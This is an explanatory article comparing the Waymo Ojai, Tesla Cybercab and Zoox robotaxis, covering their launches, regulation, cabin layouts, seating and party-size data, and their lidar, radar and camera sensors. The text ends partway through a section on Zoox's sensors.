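# Waymo Ojai, Tesla Cybercab and Zoox: three purpose-built robotaxis compared

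## The three vehicles and how each came into public service

A robotaxi is a taxi that carries passengers without a human driver. The passenger books it through a phone app, and it drives itself to the pickup point and then to the destination. Until recently, nearly all robotaxis on American streets were consumer cars with self-driving equipment added. Between 10 August and 3 September 2026, three American companies began charging fares in vehicles meant for driverless taxi work. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs an electric van called the Ojai. Tesla has a two-seat car called the Cybercab. Zoox, which Amazon bought in 2020, runs a boxy four-seater with no distinct front or back and no model name beyond "the Zoox robotaxi".

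Each vehicle has an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that do all the driving within set conditions. Sensors detect the road, the traffic and nearby people. Software identifies each object, predicts where it will be in a few seconds, chooses a path and a speed, and sends commands to the steering, motor and brakes. If the system meets a situation it cannot resolve, it has to slow down or stop on its own, because nobody on board can take over. Remote staff may then advise it, which the industry calls remote assistance.

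The "set conditions", or operating domain, are the streets, speeds, hours and weather in which the system is meant to work. For example, Zoox's paid service cannot drive on roads with speed limits above 45 mph or in heavy rain or snow, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon's Zoox starts charging for robotaxi rides in Las Vegas* (2026), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report.

An ADS differs from the driver assistance in many private cars. Tesla sells its owners software called Full Self-Driving, but they must supervise it at all times (Kothari, *Tesla Begins Cybercab Production. Now Comes The Hard Part*). The Cybercab also runs on Full Self-Driving, but no one inside the car can supervise it.

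| | Waymo Ojai | Tesla Cybercab | Zoox robotaxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Zeekr (vehicle), Waymo (self-driving system) | Tesla | Zoox |
| Seats | 4 | 2 | 4, face to face |
| Doors | Sliding | 2 | Matching doors on both sides |
| Driving direction | Forward, like an ordinary car | Forward, like an ordinary car | Either direction equally |
| Sensor types | Lidar, radar, cameras | Cameras | Lidar, radar, cameras |
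| Manual controls | Steering wheel and pedals | None | None |
| Place of manufacture | Ningbo, China; fitted out in Mesa, Arizona | Austin, Texas | Hayward, California |
| First public rides | Announced 28 May 2026, for selected riders | 3 September 2026, Austin | 10 September 2025, Las Vegas |
| First paid rides | August 2026, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco | 3 September 2026, Austin | 10 August 2026, Las Vegas |

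Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Radar uses reflected radio waves and gives speed as well as distance.

### How far each vehicle is purpose-built

A "purpose-built" robotaxi is one designed for driverless taxi service, rather than a consumer car fitted with self-driving equipment later. Journalists apply the term to all three vehicles, but not always with the same meaning. Mathews (2025), in *Amazon-owned Zoox launches free, limited public service in Las Vegas*, used it for a vehicle without the standard features of a manually driven car, such as a steering wheel, pedals and rearview mirrors. The Cybercab and the Zoox vehicle meet that definition, but the Ojai does not. Treating the term as a matter of degree seems more useful, since the three companies had very different starting points.

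The Ojai is the closest of the three to an ordinary vehicle. It came out of a partnership that Waymo and Zeekr, a brand of the Chinese carmaker Geely, announced in 2021. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Deploy Robotaxi Built With Zeekr to Expand Public Rides* (2026) describes it as a four-seat minivan designed specifically for robotaxi use, and Electrek's *Waymo starts offering rides in new Ojai robotaxi with 6th-gen Driver* says it was designed "from the ground up". But InsideEVs' *Waymo Says Its Next-Gen Ojai Robotaxis Are Ready For Prime Time* calls it a heavily modified version of an electric vehicle that Zeekr developed, which fits how the companies make it. Zeekr builds the platform, body, battery and motors in Ningbo. It ships this base vehicle, which has no self-driving equipment, to Waymo's plant in Mesa, where Waymo's staff install the sensors, computers and communications hardware.

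Waymo adds the self-driving equipment to an Ojai after the van is built, just as it does with a consumer car. The cabin sets the van apart. Waymo's *Same Driver, new vehicle* lists a low step, a flat floor, elevator-like doors, three large screens for riders, embedded braille, and a handle in the seat for people who need support getting in or out. When public rides began, AI Directory noted that the van still had a steering wheel.

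Waymo has a business reason for this halfway position. Its main product is the Waymo Driver, a self-driving system of sensors, computers and software that it can fit to different vehicles, so it has less reason to design any one of them from scratch. Axios' *Zoox's big bet on robotaxis starts in Las Vegas* reports that Waymo has chosen to leave vehicle-building to others, buying cars from Jaguar, Geely and Hyundai and letting partners operate its depots. In July 2026 Waymo was already testing the same generation of the Driver on a Hyundai Ioniq 5, with a specialist on board.

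Tesla designed the Cybercab itself, with two seats, two doors and no steering wheel or pedals, so passengers cannot take over in an emergency. Quartz (2026) reported that Tesla was also assembling a version with a steering wheel. According to Kothari, in *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*, Tesla said in November that it was inviting selected customers to buy a Cybercab for private use if they subscribed monthly to the self-driving software. Because some buyers would use it for their own trips, the Cybercab is better described as a car for driverless travel in general, with taxi service as its first use.

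Zoox went furthest of the three, designing its vehicle from scratch instead of converting an existing car. Axios reports that it also manufactures the vehicle and operates the depots. The vehicle can drive in either direction. Passengers sit facing each other, and the wide, symmetrical doors open only on the safest side of the street. According to the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements* (2026), the vehicle has no brake pedal because it is "designed never to be operated by a human driver". In Axios' judgement, Zoox's approach gives it many more things to get right than a company that buys its vehicles.

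Like Zoox, Cruise designed a vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals. Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, unveiled the Origin, a driverless shuttle with facing seats, in January 2020. General Motors halted work on the Origin in July 2024 and stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business that December, before the vehicle had entered public service.

### From first riders to first fares

Zoox was the first of the three to carry the public, a year before Tesla. It opened a free service in Las Vegas on 10 September 2025. Riders could travel only between a few approved stops, including Resorts World, the Luxor and Topgolf. Zoox then had about 50 vehicles across Las Vegas and San Francisco. It began offering free public rides in San Francisco before the end of the year.

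The rides were free because Zoox had no permission to charge. Mathews reported that Zoox had planned a paid service by the end of 2025 but had stopped committing to that date. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets and enforces US vehicle safety standards, gave federal permission on 30 July 2026 by temporarily exempting Zoox from parts of eight standards. Funk and O'Neil (2026), in *A robotaxi with no steering wheel just got the green light*, noted that Zoox still needed state and local approval before it could charge passengers.

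That took less than two weeks in Las Vegas, where Zoox began charging on 10 August. Insurance Journal's *Amazon's Zoox to Levy Fares, in US First for Controls-Free Taxis* (2026) identifies this as the first time anyone in the United States had charged for rides in an autonomous vehicle without driver controls. The fare combines a base price with distance and time, plus a fee for airport trips. Zoox gave few specifics but said its prices would compete with the "comfort" tier of ride-hailing, a step above the cheapest Uber or Lyft, according to TNW's *Zoox will start charging for robotaxi rides in Las Vegas*. Elsewhere the company had to wait for further approvals, and its San Francisco rides were still free in September, according to TechSpot's *Zoox is taking on Waymo in San Francisco with free rides* (2026).

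Waymo's route to public service was shorter. Its employees had been taking driverless trips in the Ojai for months when the company announced free rides for selected members of the public in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles on 28 May 2026. The date of the first public trip is less certain. Electrek wrote that the rides were beginning, while Waymo wrote in its own post that it would welcome the first riders "in the coming weeks". By 26 August Waymo had opened the van to all riders in the same three cities. A spokesperson told ABC15, a Phoenix television station, that the company was ready to begin commercial operations after months of free trips and feedback. About 300 Ojais were in the commercial fleet by then, according to AutoTechInsight's *Waymo opens Ojai robo-taxi to all riders in three US markets* (2026).

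The Cybercab was the last of the three to carry the public. Tesla showed the design in 2024 and announced on 17 February 2026 that the first car had come off the line at its Texas factory. Continuous production started in April, when Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, warned investors that output would be very slow at first and would climb steeply only towards the end of the year. He did not expect the car to bring in material revenue before 2027.

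Tesla's Cybercab began giving rides in Austin on Thursday 3 September, at a launch event for invited guests. *Tesla Cybercab Is Now Taking Paying Customers In Austin* (Smith, 2026) reports that Tesla opened the car to paying customers through its app that same night. Customers could not request a Cybercab. The app assigned one based on group size and which vehicles were free. The day after the launch, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car meets federal safety standards, according to *Federal regulators are investigating Musk's new steering-wheel-free Cybercabs a day after launch* (Condon, 2026). Tesla kept running the service, and by 19 November it was adding Cybercabs in Dallas.

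Zoox began charging fares eleven months after its first public ride, and Waymo began charging for the Ojai after about three months. The Cybercab carried paying passengers from its first public ride. These gaps do not show which vehicle was most ready. Zoox had to wait for a federal decision that Waymo did not need, because the Ojai keeps its steering wheel and pedals. Tesla had itself declared that the Cybercab met the standards, and it already had a taxi service to put the car into.

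### The older fleets

Waymo and Tesla had other robotaxis on the road before the Ojai and Cybercab, and still run them. Much of the evidence available for comparing safety, cost and reliability comes from those older cars.

Waymo's older car is the Jaguar I-PACE, an electric crossover that Jaguar designed for private buyers. It remains in service, and in Los Angeles it operates alongside the Ojai, Garcia (2026) reported in *Waymo launches new Ojai electric vans in Los Angeles*. In September, Waymo published a safety analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas. The data end in late June 2026, about a month after Waymo announced public rides in the Ojai, so the van can account for very little of the total.

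The Ojai differs from Waymo's earlier vehicles in its equipment as well as its body. It is the first to carry the sixth-generation Waymo Driver, which has fewer sensors than the previous generation. Waymo calls the new system an evolution of the old, and it is reasonable to expect much of the record to carry over, but how much can be determined only from miles driven in the Ojai.

Tesla's older robotaxi is the Model Y, an SUV that it also sells to consumers in large numbers. Model Ys had been giving rides in Austin for more than a year when the Cybercab joined them. In November 2026 Tesla's service covered eight cities in Texas and Florida, six of which still used only Model Ys. Tesla's record is harder to interpret than Waymo's because a Tesla employee was in the car for much of the time. Mathews described safety monitors in the front passenger seat in Austin in 2025, and in February 2026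 the website Robotaxi Tracker counted only seven Teslas in the city operating without a supervisor on board. Tesla's cars in the San Francisco Bay Area are not robotaxis in the strict sense, because California's rules still require them to have a supervising driver. Tesla also plans a Model Y without a steering wheel or pedals, which would make it more like the Cybercab.

Zoox has no older public fleet. By August 2026, its purpose-built vehicle had covered more than 3 million miles on public roads and carried about 1 million riders in Las Vegas, San Francisco, Austin and Miami. Those figures describe the vehicle that passengers now pay to ride in, whereas the Jaguar and Model Y records come from different vehicles than the Ojai and the Cybercab. But the distance is roughly a ninetieth of what Waymo has analyzed, which is very little data for estimating how often rare events such as serious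 crashes occur.

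## Bodies, seats and how many people each vehicle carries

Removing the driver from a taxi frees a seat, but someone or something still has to do the driver's other jobs, such as loading suitcases, helping people in and checking that the doors are shut. Waymo's Jaguar I-PACE cannot close a door that a passenger has left open, and it cannot drive off until somebody does. In early 2026, Waymo ran a trial in Atlanta that paid DoorDash couriers to close doors left open.

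### The Ojai

The Ojai is a van with sliding doors, which let riders get out beside a wall or a parked car and do not swing into the path of a passing cyclist. Sliding doors are also easy to motorize.

The Ojai seats four, while a typical American minivan seats seven or eight. Much of the Ojai's volume therefore goes to space around each passenger, and some goes to the driver's position, which the van still has. Waymo compares the interior to a living room. Electric vehicles can have a flat floor because the battery usually sits under it and no exhaust or driveshaft runs down the middle. Riders can slide across the Ojai's cabin or stand a suitcase by their feet. Waymo gave no luggage volume when it announced public rides, but a four-seat van should handle airport trips better than a small car.

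A tall, upright body pushes more air aside than a low one, so it uses more energy at higher speeds. Tesla began designing the Cybercab with this problem.

### The Cybercab

Tesla designed the Cybercab to carry two people on as little energy as possible. Electrek (2026) describes a teardrop body that narrows sharply towards the rear and favours aerodynamics over cargo space. Omitting the steering column, pedals and rear seat also saves weight, but newmobility.news' *Tesla Cybercab certified as the most efficient EV ever built* (2026) attributes most of the efficiency to the shape.

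The physics is simple enough to write down. At a steady speed on a level road, a car's motor works against air drag and the rolling resistance of the tires:

F = ½ρC<sub>d</sub>Av² + C<sub>r</sub>mg

Here ρ is the density of air, C<sub>d</sub> the drag coefficient (lower when air flows more smoothly around the body), A the frontal area, v the speed, C<sub>r</sub> the rolling resistance coefficient of the tires, m the mass and g the acceleration of gravity. Energy per mile is this force times one mile. Seating two people side by side with nothing behind them makes the car lighter and lets the body taper early, which reduces m and C<sub>d</sub>. A low roof reduces A. Air drag grows with the square of speed, so it is nearly seven times as strong at 65 mph as at 25 mph. The teardrop shape therefore helps most on freeways, while low weight matters more in slow city traffic.

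InsideEVs' *Full Tesla Cybercab Specs* lists a 48 kWh battery, a 219-horsepower motor and a weight of 3,113 pounds, about 700 pounds less than the lightest Model 3. The specifications come from documents Tesla had to file with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which certifies the range and energy use of electric cars. The motor drives the front wheels, a first for Tesla.

Published range figures for the Cybercab differ widely, mostly because they measure different things. Motor1's *Tesla Cybercab Finally Reveals Key Specs* reports 418 miles, a laboratory result before the usual correction for real driving. InsideEVs applied a correction of about 30% and got 293 miles, and Tesla's own claim is close to 300. Electrek puts energy use at 165 watt-hours per mile, and dividing the battery's capacity by that gives 291 miles. So about 290 miles looks right for a full charge, though winter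 heating and an aging battery will lower it.

The Cybercab's range is plenty for a taxi. Waymo's cars drove 8.4 million miles on 1.26 million trips in December 2025, according to Platform Aeronaut, a website that compiles robotaxi companies' reports to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). That averages 6.7 miles per trip, including the miles driven empty. At the same average, a Cybercab could complete about 43 trips on one charge.

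When Tesla unveiled the Cybercab in 2024, it said the car would charge wirelessly. A coil in a pad on the ground creates a changing magnetic field, and a second coil under the car turns the field back into electric current. This suits a driverless fleet because nobody has to plug the car in. But the car has to park accurately over the pad, and the transfer usually wastes somewhat more energy than a cable.

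The Cybercab's two doors open upwards. Like the Ojai's, they stay out of a cyclist's path, but they need clear space overhead, and a low car is harder to climb out of than a van. Luggage goes behind the seats. According to Sina Tech's *特斯拉Cybercab参数曝光，续航672公里、成本3万美元* (2026), which draws on the same EPA documents, the car can weigh up to 3,730 pounds fully loaded. That leaves 617 pounds for people and bags, or a little over 200 pounds of bags with two 200-pound adults. Most riders will run out of space before they reach that limit.

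### The Zoox robotaxi

Zoox's vehicle is 12 feet long, according to Axios' *Zoox unveils a modern stagecoach for the driverless era*. That is about three and a half feet shorter than a Tesla Model 3. It fits four people into that length because it has two benches and no hood or driver's position.

The Zoox vehicle is symmetrical, with sensors and steering at both ends, so it drives the same way in either direction. In a hotel forecourt with no room for a U-turn, an ordinary car would have to back out or make a three-point turn among pedestrians. The Zoox vehicle can let its passengers out and leave with its other end in front. Its software then treats the old rear as the front, and the white and red lights switch ends.

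This saves time in driveways, dead ends, parking garages and crowded pickup zones. It saves much less on an ordinary two-way street, where a vehicle at the right-hand curb still has to leave in the direction of its lane, because swapping ends would send it into oncoming traffic.

Steering all four wheels also lets a vehicle turn more tightly. In the simplest geometric model, a vehicle with wheelbase L that turns its front wheels by an angle δ follows a circle of radius L / tan δ. If the rear wheels turn by the same angle in the opposite direction, the radius halves to L / (2 tan δ). A short vehicle that turns this tightly can use curb space that a van could not.

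Facing seats make crash protection harder. In a normal car everyone faces forward, and in a frontal crash the seat belts and front airbags restrain them. A passenger facing backward is instead pressed into the seat, so the seatback and headrest have to take the load. Each Zoox bench faces forward on some journeys and backward on others, so every seat has to protect its occupant whichever way it is facing. The vehicle also has no dashboard or steering wheel to hold a front airbag, and passengers sit within reach of the knees of those opposite. Zoox developed its own airbag system for this layout.

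Jesse Levinson, Zoox's co-founder and chief technology officer, argues that Zoox's layout is "dramatically more social" for friends (Rogelberg, 2025, *Amazon’s ride-hailing exec wants to ‘move people around’ in robotaxis*). Most Zoox riders, however, seem to travel alone. In June 2026 the company's California service carried 16,047 passengers on 13,386 trips, an average of 1.2 per trip, according to Platform Aeronaut. If every trip had at least one passenger, at most a fifth carried two or more. Those rides were free and many riders may have been trying the service out, so paying customers could behave differently.

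Axios reports that Zoox uses cameras, rather than a driver, to check whether the cabin is clean before the next pickup, and that the system alerts riders who leave a phone or a coffee behind.

The Zoox vehicle's top speed is 75 mph, above the 45 mph limit on the roads its paid service may use. When Zoox unveiled it in December 2020, the company gave the battery capacity as 133 kWh, almost three times the Cybercab's, and said this was enough for up to 16 hours of driving. Zoox's *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025), a letter to the federal safety regulator, classes the vehicle as a sedan and gives its maximum loaded weight as 3,000 kg, against about 1,690 kg for the Cybercab. Per seat, Zoox's vehicle is lighter, at 750 kg against about 850 kg, so the Cybercab moves people with less weight only when Zoox's extra seats would have been empty.

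In June 2026 Zoox showed an updated vehicle, whose design it calls "production intent," according to Quartz (2026). The changes are modest. Engadget's *Amazon Zoox's latest robotaxi looks (marginally) less like a toy car* lists extra padding, more contoured benches and headrests, lighter colors, a more vivid touchscreen and larger cupholders. A two-way speaker and microphone on the door now let riders talk to people in the street and emergency crews talk to Zoox's support staff. The four facing seats, four-wheel steering and top speed stayed the same, according to Alvarez (2026). Zoox had feedback from half a million riders by then and evidently took the complaints to be about comfort.

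### How many people travel together

Critics questioned the Cybercab's two seats as soon as Tesla showed it. The Autopian published *Does It Make Any Sense That The Tesla ‘Cybercab’ Only Seats Two?* (2024) the next day. Tesla says most journeys need no more. The Tesla news site Teslarati quotes Lars Moravy, Tesla's head of vehicle engineering, as saying that "over 90% of vehicle miles traveled are with two or fewer passengers". It also reports a lower figure, 82% of miles, from the Cybercab's lead engineer. The lower figure leaves 18% of miles that a two-seater cannot handle, roughly double the share implied by Moravy's.

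Both figures also describe miles driven, apparently in vehicles of all kinds, whereas a taxi company needs to know how many people are in each party that books a ride. Waymo's California filings come much closer to measuring that. Karim Dia Toubajie, a product designer at Toyota Europe, published a breakdown for the third quarter of 2025, which Teslarati reproduced: 71% of trips had one passenger, 15% had two, 6% had three, 3% had four and 5% had none. Tesla North's *Tesla’s Two-Seat Cybercab Design Justified by New Waymo Data* (2025) suggests that the trips with nobody on board were probably deliveries. Without those trips, about 75% had one passenger and 16% had two, so parties of one or two made up a little over 90%.

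These shares come second-hand from a social media post, but they are probably about right. They imply an average of 1.38 passengers per occupied trip. Waymo's monthly totals for the same quarter, compiled by Platform Aeronaut, give 1.40. *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) reports the same average over 13.8 million California trips between August 2023 and December 2025. Ride-hailing with human drivers is similar, at roughly 1.4 to 1.5 passengers per trip.

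Counting miles instead of trips makes little difference. In that quarter Waymo's cars averaged 1.34 passengers per occupied mile, slightly below the average per trip, so larger groups seem to take somewhat shorter rides. Moravy's 90% therefore fits Waymo's riders fairly well, better than his colleague's 82%.

The 2026 data are harder to interpret. Waymo's average was about 1.26 passengers per trip in March, 1.56 in April, and near 1.59 in May and June. Riders do not change their habits that much in a month, and the jump falls exactly between two quarterly filings, so a change in reporting seems the likelier cause. The monthly totals for 2026 are also incomplete. The correct level matters because, if every trip carries at least one passenger, an average of 1.26 means that at most 13% of trips can have three or more, while 1.59 would allow up to 30%.

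Waymo's filings also don't fully reflect demand from larger groups, because they count only trips taken in cars that carry at most four passengers. A group of five or six has to book two cars or travel some other way.

### Two-seat, four-seat and mixed fleets

Based on the party sizes in Waymo's 2025 data, 100 ride requests would include 75 people alone, 16 pairs, 6 groups of three and 3 groups of four, for a total of 137 passengers.

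| Fleet | Car trips | Passengers carried | Seats filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-seaters, larger groups refused | 91 | 107 | 59% |
| Two-seaters, two cars for each larger group | 109 | 137 | 63% |
| Four-seaters | 100 | 137 | 34% |

The last column supports the case for the Cybercab, since two-thirds of the seats in a four-seat fleet travel empty. Toubajie made the same point about Waymo, that the vehicle usually "significantly outweighs the needs of the trip". A fleet of two-seaters has to make 9% more car trips to carry everyone, so it costs less overall if each trip costs at least 8% less than a trip in a four-seater. That saving does not seem hard to achieve with a car that is so much smaller and lighter.

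Refusing the larger groups leaves only 9 in 100 requests unserved, but those nine groups contain 30 of the 137 passengers, or 22%. The result also depends on the mix of group sizes. If 85 of the 100 requests came from one or two riders, 12 from groups of three or four, and 3 from groups of five or six, two-seaters would need 118 car trips to carry everyone and four-seaters would need 103. A nightlife district or an airport might well have a mix closer to this one than to Waymo's average.

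Sending two cars also works only for some groups. Four adults going to dinner can split up, though the ride is less pleasant, but a parent with two small children can't. *Understanding Party Size in Ride-Hailing* (Dean, 2025) used a household travel survey from Minneapolis–St. Paul and found that households with more children were significantly more likely to book rides as a group. Lower-income households used ride-hailing less than others but tended to travel in larger parties when they did. The tenth of customers whom a two-seat fleet serves worst therefore includes a disproportionate share of families with children and lower-income riders.

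Tesla plans to use larger cars alongside its two-seaters. Its app assigns cars by group size, so it can send a larger group a Model Y. Larger groups may have to wait longer, though, because fewer of the cars nearby can take them.

The delay can be roughly estimated by assuming that idle cars are scattered at random, with a density of λ per square mile. The average straight-line distance to the nearest one is then 1 / (2√λ). If only a fraction f of the cars are large enough, the distance grows by a factor of 1 / √f. In a city of 100 square miles with 100 idle cars, the nearest is half a mile away on average, or two minutes at 15 mph. If only ten of them are Model Ys, the nearest car large enough for a family of four is 1.6 miles away on average, or more than six minutes.

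Waymo's party sizes would suggest a Model Y share of about 10%, but at that share larger groups would wait about three times as long as they would if every car had enough seats. Tesla would need Model Ys to be 25% of its idle cars to keep the wait to twice as long, and 44% to keep it to one and a half times, which would remove much of the saving from small cars. Real streets, uneven demand and cars that can be booked before they finish a trip will all change these numbers, but the pattern should hold. Having four times as many cars of each kind would halve every wait.

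For now, most of Tesla's cities have only Model Ys, so a group of four there is at no disadvantage. The waiting problem will arise only if Cybercabs come to make up most of the fleet, as Tesla intends.

### Disabled riders and children

Driverless taxis appeal to blind people, who cannot drive and whom human drivers sometimes refuse because of a guide dog. The National Federation of the Blind has supported the technology for years. The difficulty is finding the right car at a busy curb and operating it. Waymo's Ojai has braille in its cabin and works with screen readers, which turn text into speech. Zoox's app lets riders choose a distinctive sound and light signal for their vehicle, which Axios describes as a way to pick it out in a crowded pickup zone.

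Wheelchair users who can move to a car seat need an easy way in and somewhere to put the chair. The Ojai's low step, flat floor and seat-mounted handle make getting in easier, and its van body has more room for a folded chair than the two-seat Cybercab with its tapering tail. People who stay in their wheelchair need a ramp or lift, enough headroom and floor space, and straps that hold the chair in a crash. Waymo mentioned none of these when it introduced the Ojai. The Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund, a legal advocacy group, has argued that companies should design autonomous vehicles from the start to carry people in their wheelchairs.

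Waymo has offered wheelchair-accessible rides in vans with human drivers, run by a partner company. A separate accessible fleet has the same weakness as a small number of Model Ys, but to a greater degree. If 2% of the vehicles in a city can take an occupied wheelchair, the formula above puts the nearest one seven times as far away as the nearest vehicle of any kind. California collects figures that could show how often this leaves people without a ride. As of April 2024, CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting* required companies in the state's pilot program to report how many accessible rides people requested and how many of those requests failed because no suitable vehicle was available.

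Small children raise problems for both the Cybercab and Zoox's vehicle. NHTSA advises parents to keep children in the back seat through age 12, but the Cybercab has no back seat, and it has room for only one child with one adult. An infant seat faces backwards so that its shell supports the baby's head and neck in a frontal crash. Zoox's vehicle can drive with either end in front, so an infant seat strapped to one of its benches would face backwards in one direction of travel and forwards in the other. To keep an infant protected, the vehicle would have to detect the seat and keep the same end in front for the whole trip.

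## Lidar, radar and cameras compared with cameras alone

Waymo and Zoox combine cameras with lidar and radar, which measure distance directly, while Tesla's software estimates distance from video. Using cameras alone makes the car cheaper and simpler to build. Whether it makes the car less safe depends largely on how often lidar or radar would still work when cameras fail, and on whether the software detects the failure in time.

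### How each sensor measures the road

A camera records the brightness and color of the light that reaches it from each direction. Of the sensors on these vehicles, only ordinary cameras can tell a red light from a green one, so every robotaxi needs them. But an image does not record how far the light has traveled, and software has to infer it. Apparent size is one clue. If an object of height H fills h pixels from top to bottom, its distance is roughly

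d = fH / h

where f is the focal length of the lens, expressed in pixels. With f = 2,000, a person 1.7 m tall fills 68 pixels at 50 m and 17 pixels at 200 m. Measuring one pixel too few puts the person less than a meter too far away in the first case and 12.5 m too far in the second. The software also has to guess the height correctly. If it takes a child of 1.2 m for an adult of 1.7 m, it overestimates the distance by about 40%.

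Good software combines many more clues, such as where an object touches the road and how it shifts between video frames as the car moves. Movement helps least with objects straight ahead, because they stay in nearly the same place in the image and only grow, while objects beside the road sweep across it as the car passes.

Cameras also depend on external light. A low sun can push pixels to their maximum value, erasing detail around the sun. At night, images become noisy because little light reaches the sensor. A splash of mud on the lens can also hide a pedestrian.

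Lidar supplies its own light and converts the timing of each reflected pulse into a distance:

d = ct / 2

where c is the speed of light and t is the time between sending the pulse and detecting its return. The division by two is there because the light travels out and back. A reflection that arrives after 400 billionths of a second comes from an object 60 m away. Accuracy to the centimeter requires timing to within about 67 trillionths of a second. By repeating the measurement in many directions, lidar builds a "point cloud", a three-dimensional map of the surfaces around the vehicle. It works equally well at night.

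Raindrops and spray from other vehicles reflect lidar's laser pulses, so they can produce false points and weaken the return from objects behind them. Road signs have a coating that sends light straight back to its source, and the return can be strong enough to overwhelm the detector and smear the sign across neighboring points.

Fog impairs both lidar and cameras, and it affects lidar more than people often assume. Meteorologists define visibility as roughly the distance over which the air removes 95% of a beam of light. A lidar pulse covers that full distance when it travels to an object half as far away and back, so only about 5% of the light that would have returned in clear air survives. Light from the same object crosses the fog only once to reach a camera, and about 22% survives. Lidar can still work better than a camera, because the system can filter out reflections that arrive too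 early, while a camera cannot separate light scattered by the fog from light from the scene.

Radar copes much better with fog, because its waves are about 4 mm long, hundreds of times the width of a fog droplet. It gets distance from the delay of the echo and speed from the Doppler effect, the same change of pitch that a listener hears when an ambulance passes. An object approaching at speed v raises the frequency of the echo by

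Δf = 2vf<sub>0</sub> / c

where f<sub>0</sub> is the frequency that the radar sends. For a 77 GHz radar and a car approaching at 67 mph, the change is about 15,400 Hz. Radar therefore measures speed directly, whereas a camera has to compare successive images.

Radar's weakness is coarse detail. The narrowest beam an antenna can form, in radians, is about the radar's wavelength divided by the antenna's width. A 10 cm antenna gives a beam of about 2.3 degrees. At 100 m, that beam is 4 m across, wider than a typical freeway lane, so a simple radar can easily merge a stopped car with the guardrail beside it. Many older systems also discarded echoes from stationary objects, because bridges and manhole covers produced so many of them.

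Zoox adds thermal cameras, which record the infrared radiation that warm objects give off. They can detect a pedestrian in dark clothing at night without relying on headlights. However, their images are fairly coarse and can't be used to read signs, and a person stands out less when the surroundings are close to body temperature.

Microphones help a robotaxi detect sirens and tell where they are coming from. The sound reaches the nearer of two microphones first, and the car can work out the direction from the delay, which is at most about three milliseconds for microphones a meter apart. Microphones can also pick up a siren around a corner, where cameras and lidar have no line of sight.

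### The Ojai's sensors

Waymo cut the number of sensors sharply between the Jaguar's fifth-generation system and the Ojai's sixth-generation one.

| | Jaguar I-PACE | Ojai | Cybercab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exterior cameras | 29 | 13 | 8 |
| Lidars | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Exterior radars | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 23 | 8 |

When Waymo introduced the Jaguar's sensor system, it said that one of the five lidars had a 360-degree view and the other four were placed around the sides. The Ojai's figures come from Waymo's 2024 announcement of its newer system. The total fell from 40 sensors to 23, a cut of 42.5% (usually given as 42%). Sixteen of the 17 sensors removed were cameras. Because Waymo kept nearly all of its lidar and radar, the smaller total does not suggest a move towards Tesla's camera-only approach.

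Better cameras made this possible. Waymo says it needs fewer of its new 17-megapixel imagers, the chips that turn light into a picture, than it would of 5- or 8-megapixel ones. A 17-megapixel chip has about 2.1 times as many pixels as an 8-megapixel chip, so behind the same lens it records an object with the same number of pixels at a distance about 46% greater. With a wider lens, each camera can instead cover more of the surroundings in the same detail as an 8-megapixel one, so fewer cameras are needed. However, a failed or dirty camera then leaves a larger gap, which makes overlap with the other sensors more important.

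Waymo also says the imager has a wide dynamic range, meaning it can record very bright and very dark areas in one image. A camera needs this to capture a pedestrian standing in shadow beside oncoming high beams.

The van's short-range lidars sit lower on the body and cover the ground next to the vehicle, which the roof hides from a sensor mounted on top. For example, if a sensor is 2.2 m above the road, 1 m in from the roof's edge and 30 cm above that edge, its line of sight reaches the ground more than 6 m beyond the edge. A small child or a curb could be hidden below that line. The short-range lidars also add accurate distances to what the cameras record. Waymo gives opening car doors as a case where centimeters matter.

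Waymo says changes to how its lidar illuminates a scene and processes the returns help it work through heavy freeway spray and reduce distortion around reflective signs. The new radar uses Waymo's own algorithms to perform better in rain and snow. These are the right weaknesses to work on, but Waymo's announcements give no detection rates, so it is hard to tell how much the sensors have improved.

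The sensors give overlapping views up to 500 m away, or about 17 seconds of driving at 65 mph. Cleaning equipment clears rain, grime and ice from the cameras, and Waymo can fit different parts for different climates. Microphones around the roof dome, positioned to reduce wind noise, pick up the sound of sirens and railroad crossings. Waymo has also moved more of the processing onto chips it designed, so it needs fewer separate components.

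### The Cybercab's sensors

The Cybercab has eight exterior cameras. *Tesla Cybercab Roundup* (Alvarez, 2026) places one on the front bumper, one at the rear, two on the windshield, one in each door pillar and one on each front fender. The car also has interior sensors that do not help it drive. A ninth camera watches the cabin, and its radar, above the dome lights, estimates each passenger's size and weight to control the airbags. Starting in November, Tesla added an inward-facing camera in the trunk lid, according to 网通社's *特斯拉更新Robotaxi应急方案，确认Cybercab新硬件并开放个人订购* (2026).

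The Cybercab depends more on clean lenses than the Ojai does because it has no other exterior sensors to fall back on. IT之家's *特斯拉Cybercab侧视摄像头配备喷淋清洗装置，解决自动驾驶大痛点* (2026) describes a washer inside the housing of the side cameras on an engineering car photographed in Massachusetts. Tesla's consumer cars generally lack side and rear washers, and their owners often have to stop and wipe a lens by hand, which nobody is there to do in a robotaxi. Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026) states that passengers cannot turn the climate system off completely, because air may need to keep flowing "to help maintain visibility". The airflow presumably keeps the windshield clear for the two cameras behind it.

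The car also has a microphone on each side. Tesla's *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide* (2026) describes emergency crews using them to talk with Tesla's support staff.

Alvarez reports that the Cybercab's onboard computer is similar to Hardware 4, the one in Tesla's recent consumer cars, with changes that Tesla has not disclosed. Tesla had planned to use its next chip, AI5, but could not get enough chips in time, according to Basenor's *Cybercab Launching With AI4, Not AI5*. Basenor sells Tesla accessories and relies on a well-known Tesla enthusiast, so its account of the change is less certain than the hardware itself. A faster computer can run a larger neural network on the same video in the same time, which probably matters more for a car that has to calculate every distance from video than for one that measures many distances directly.

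### Zoox's sensors

Zoox combines cameras, lidar, radar, thermal cameras and microphones. It groups the main sensors at the four upper corners of the vehicle, where each group has a 270-degree view.

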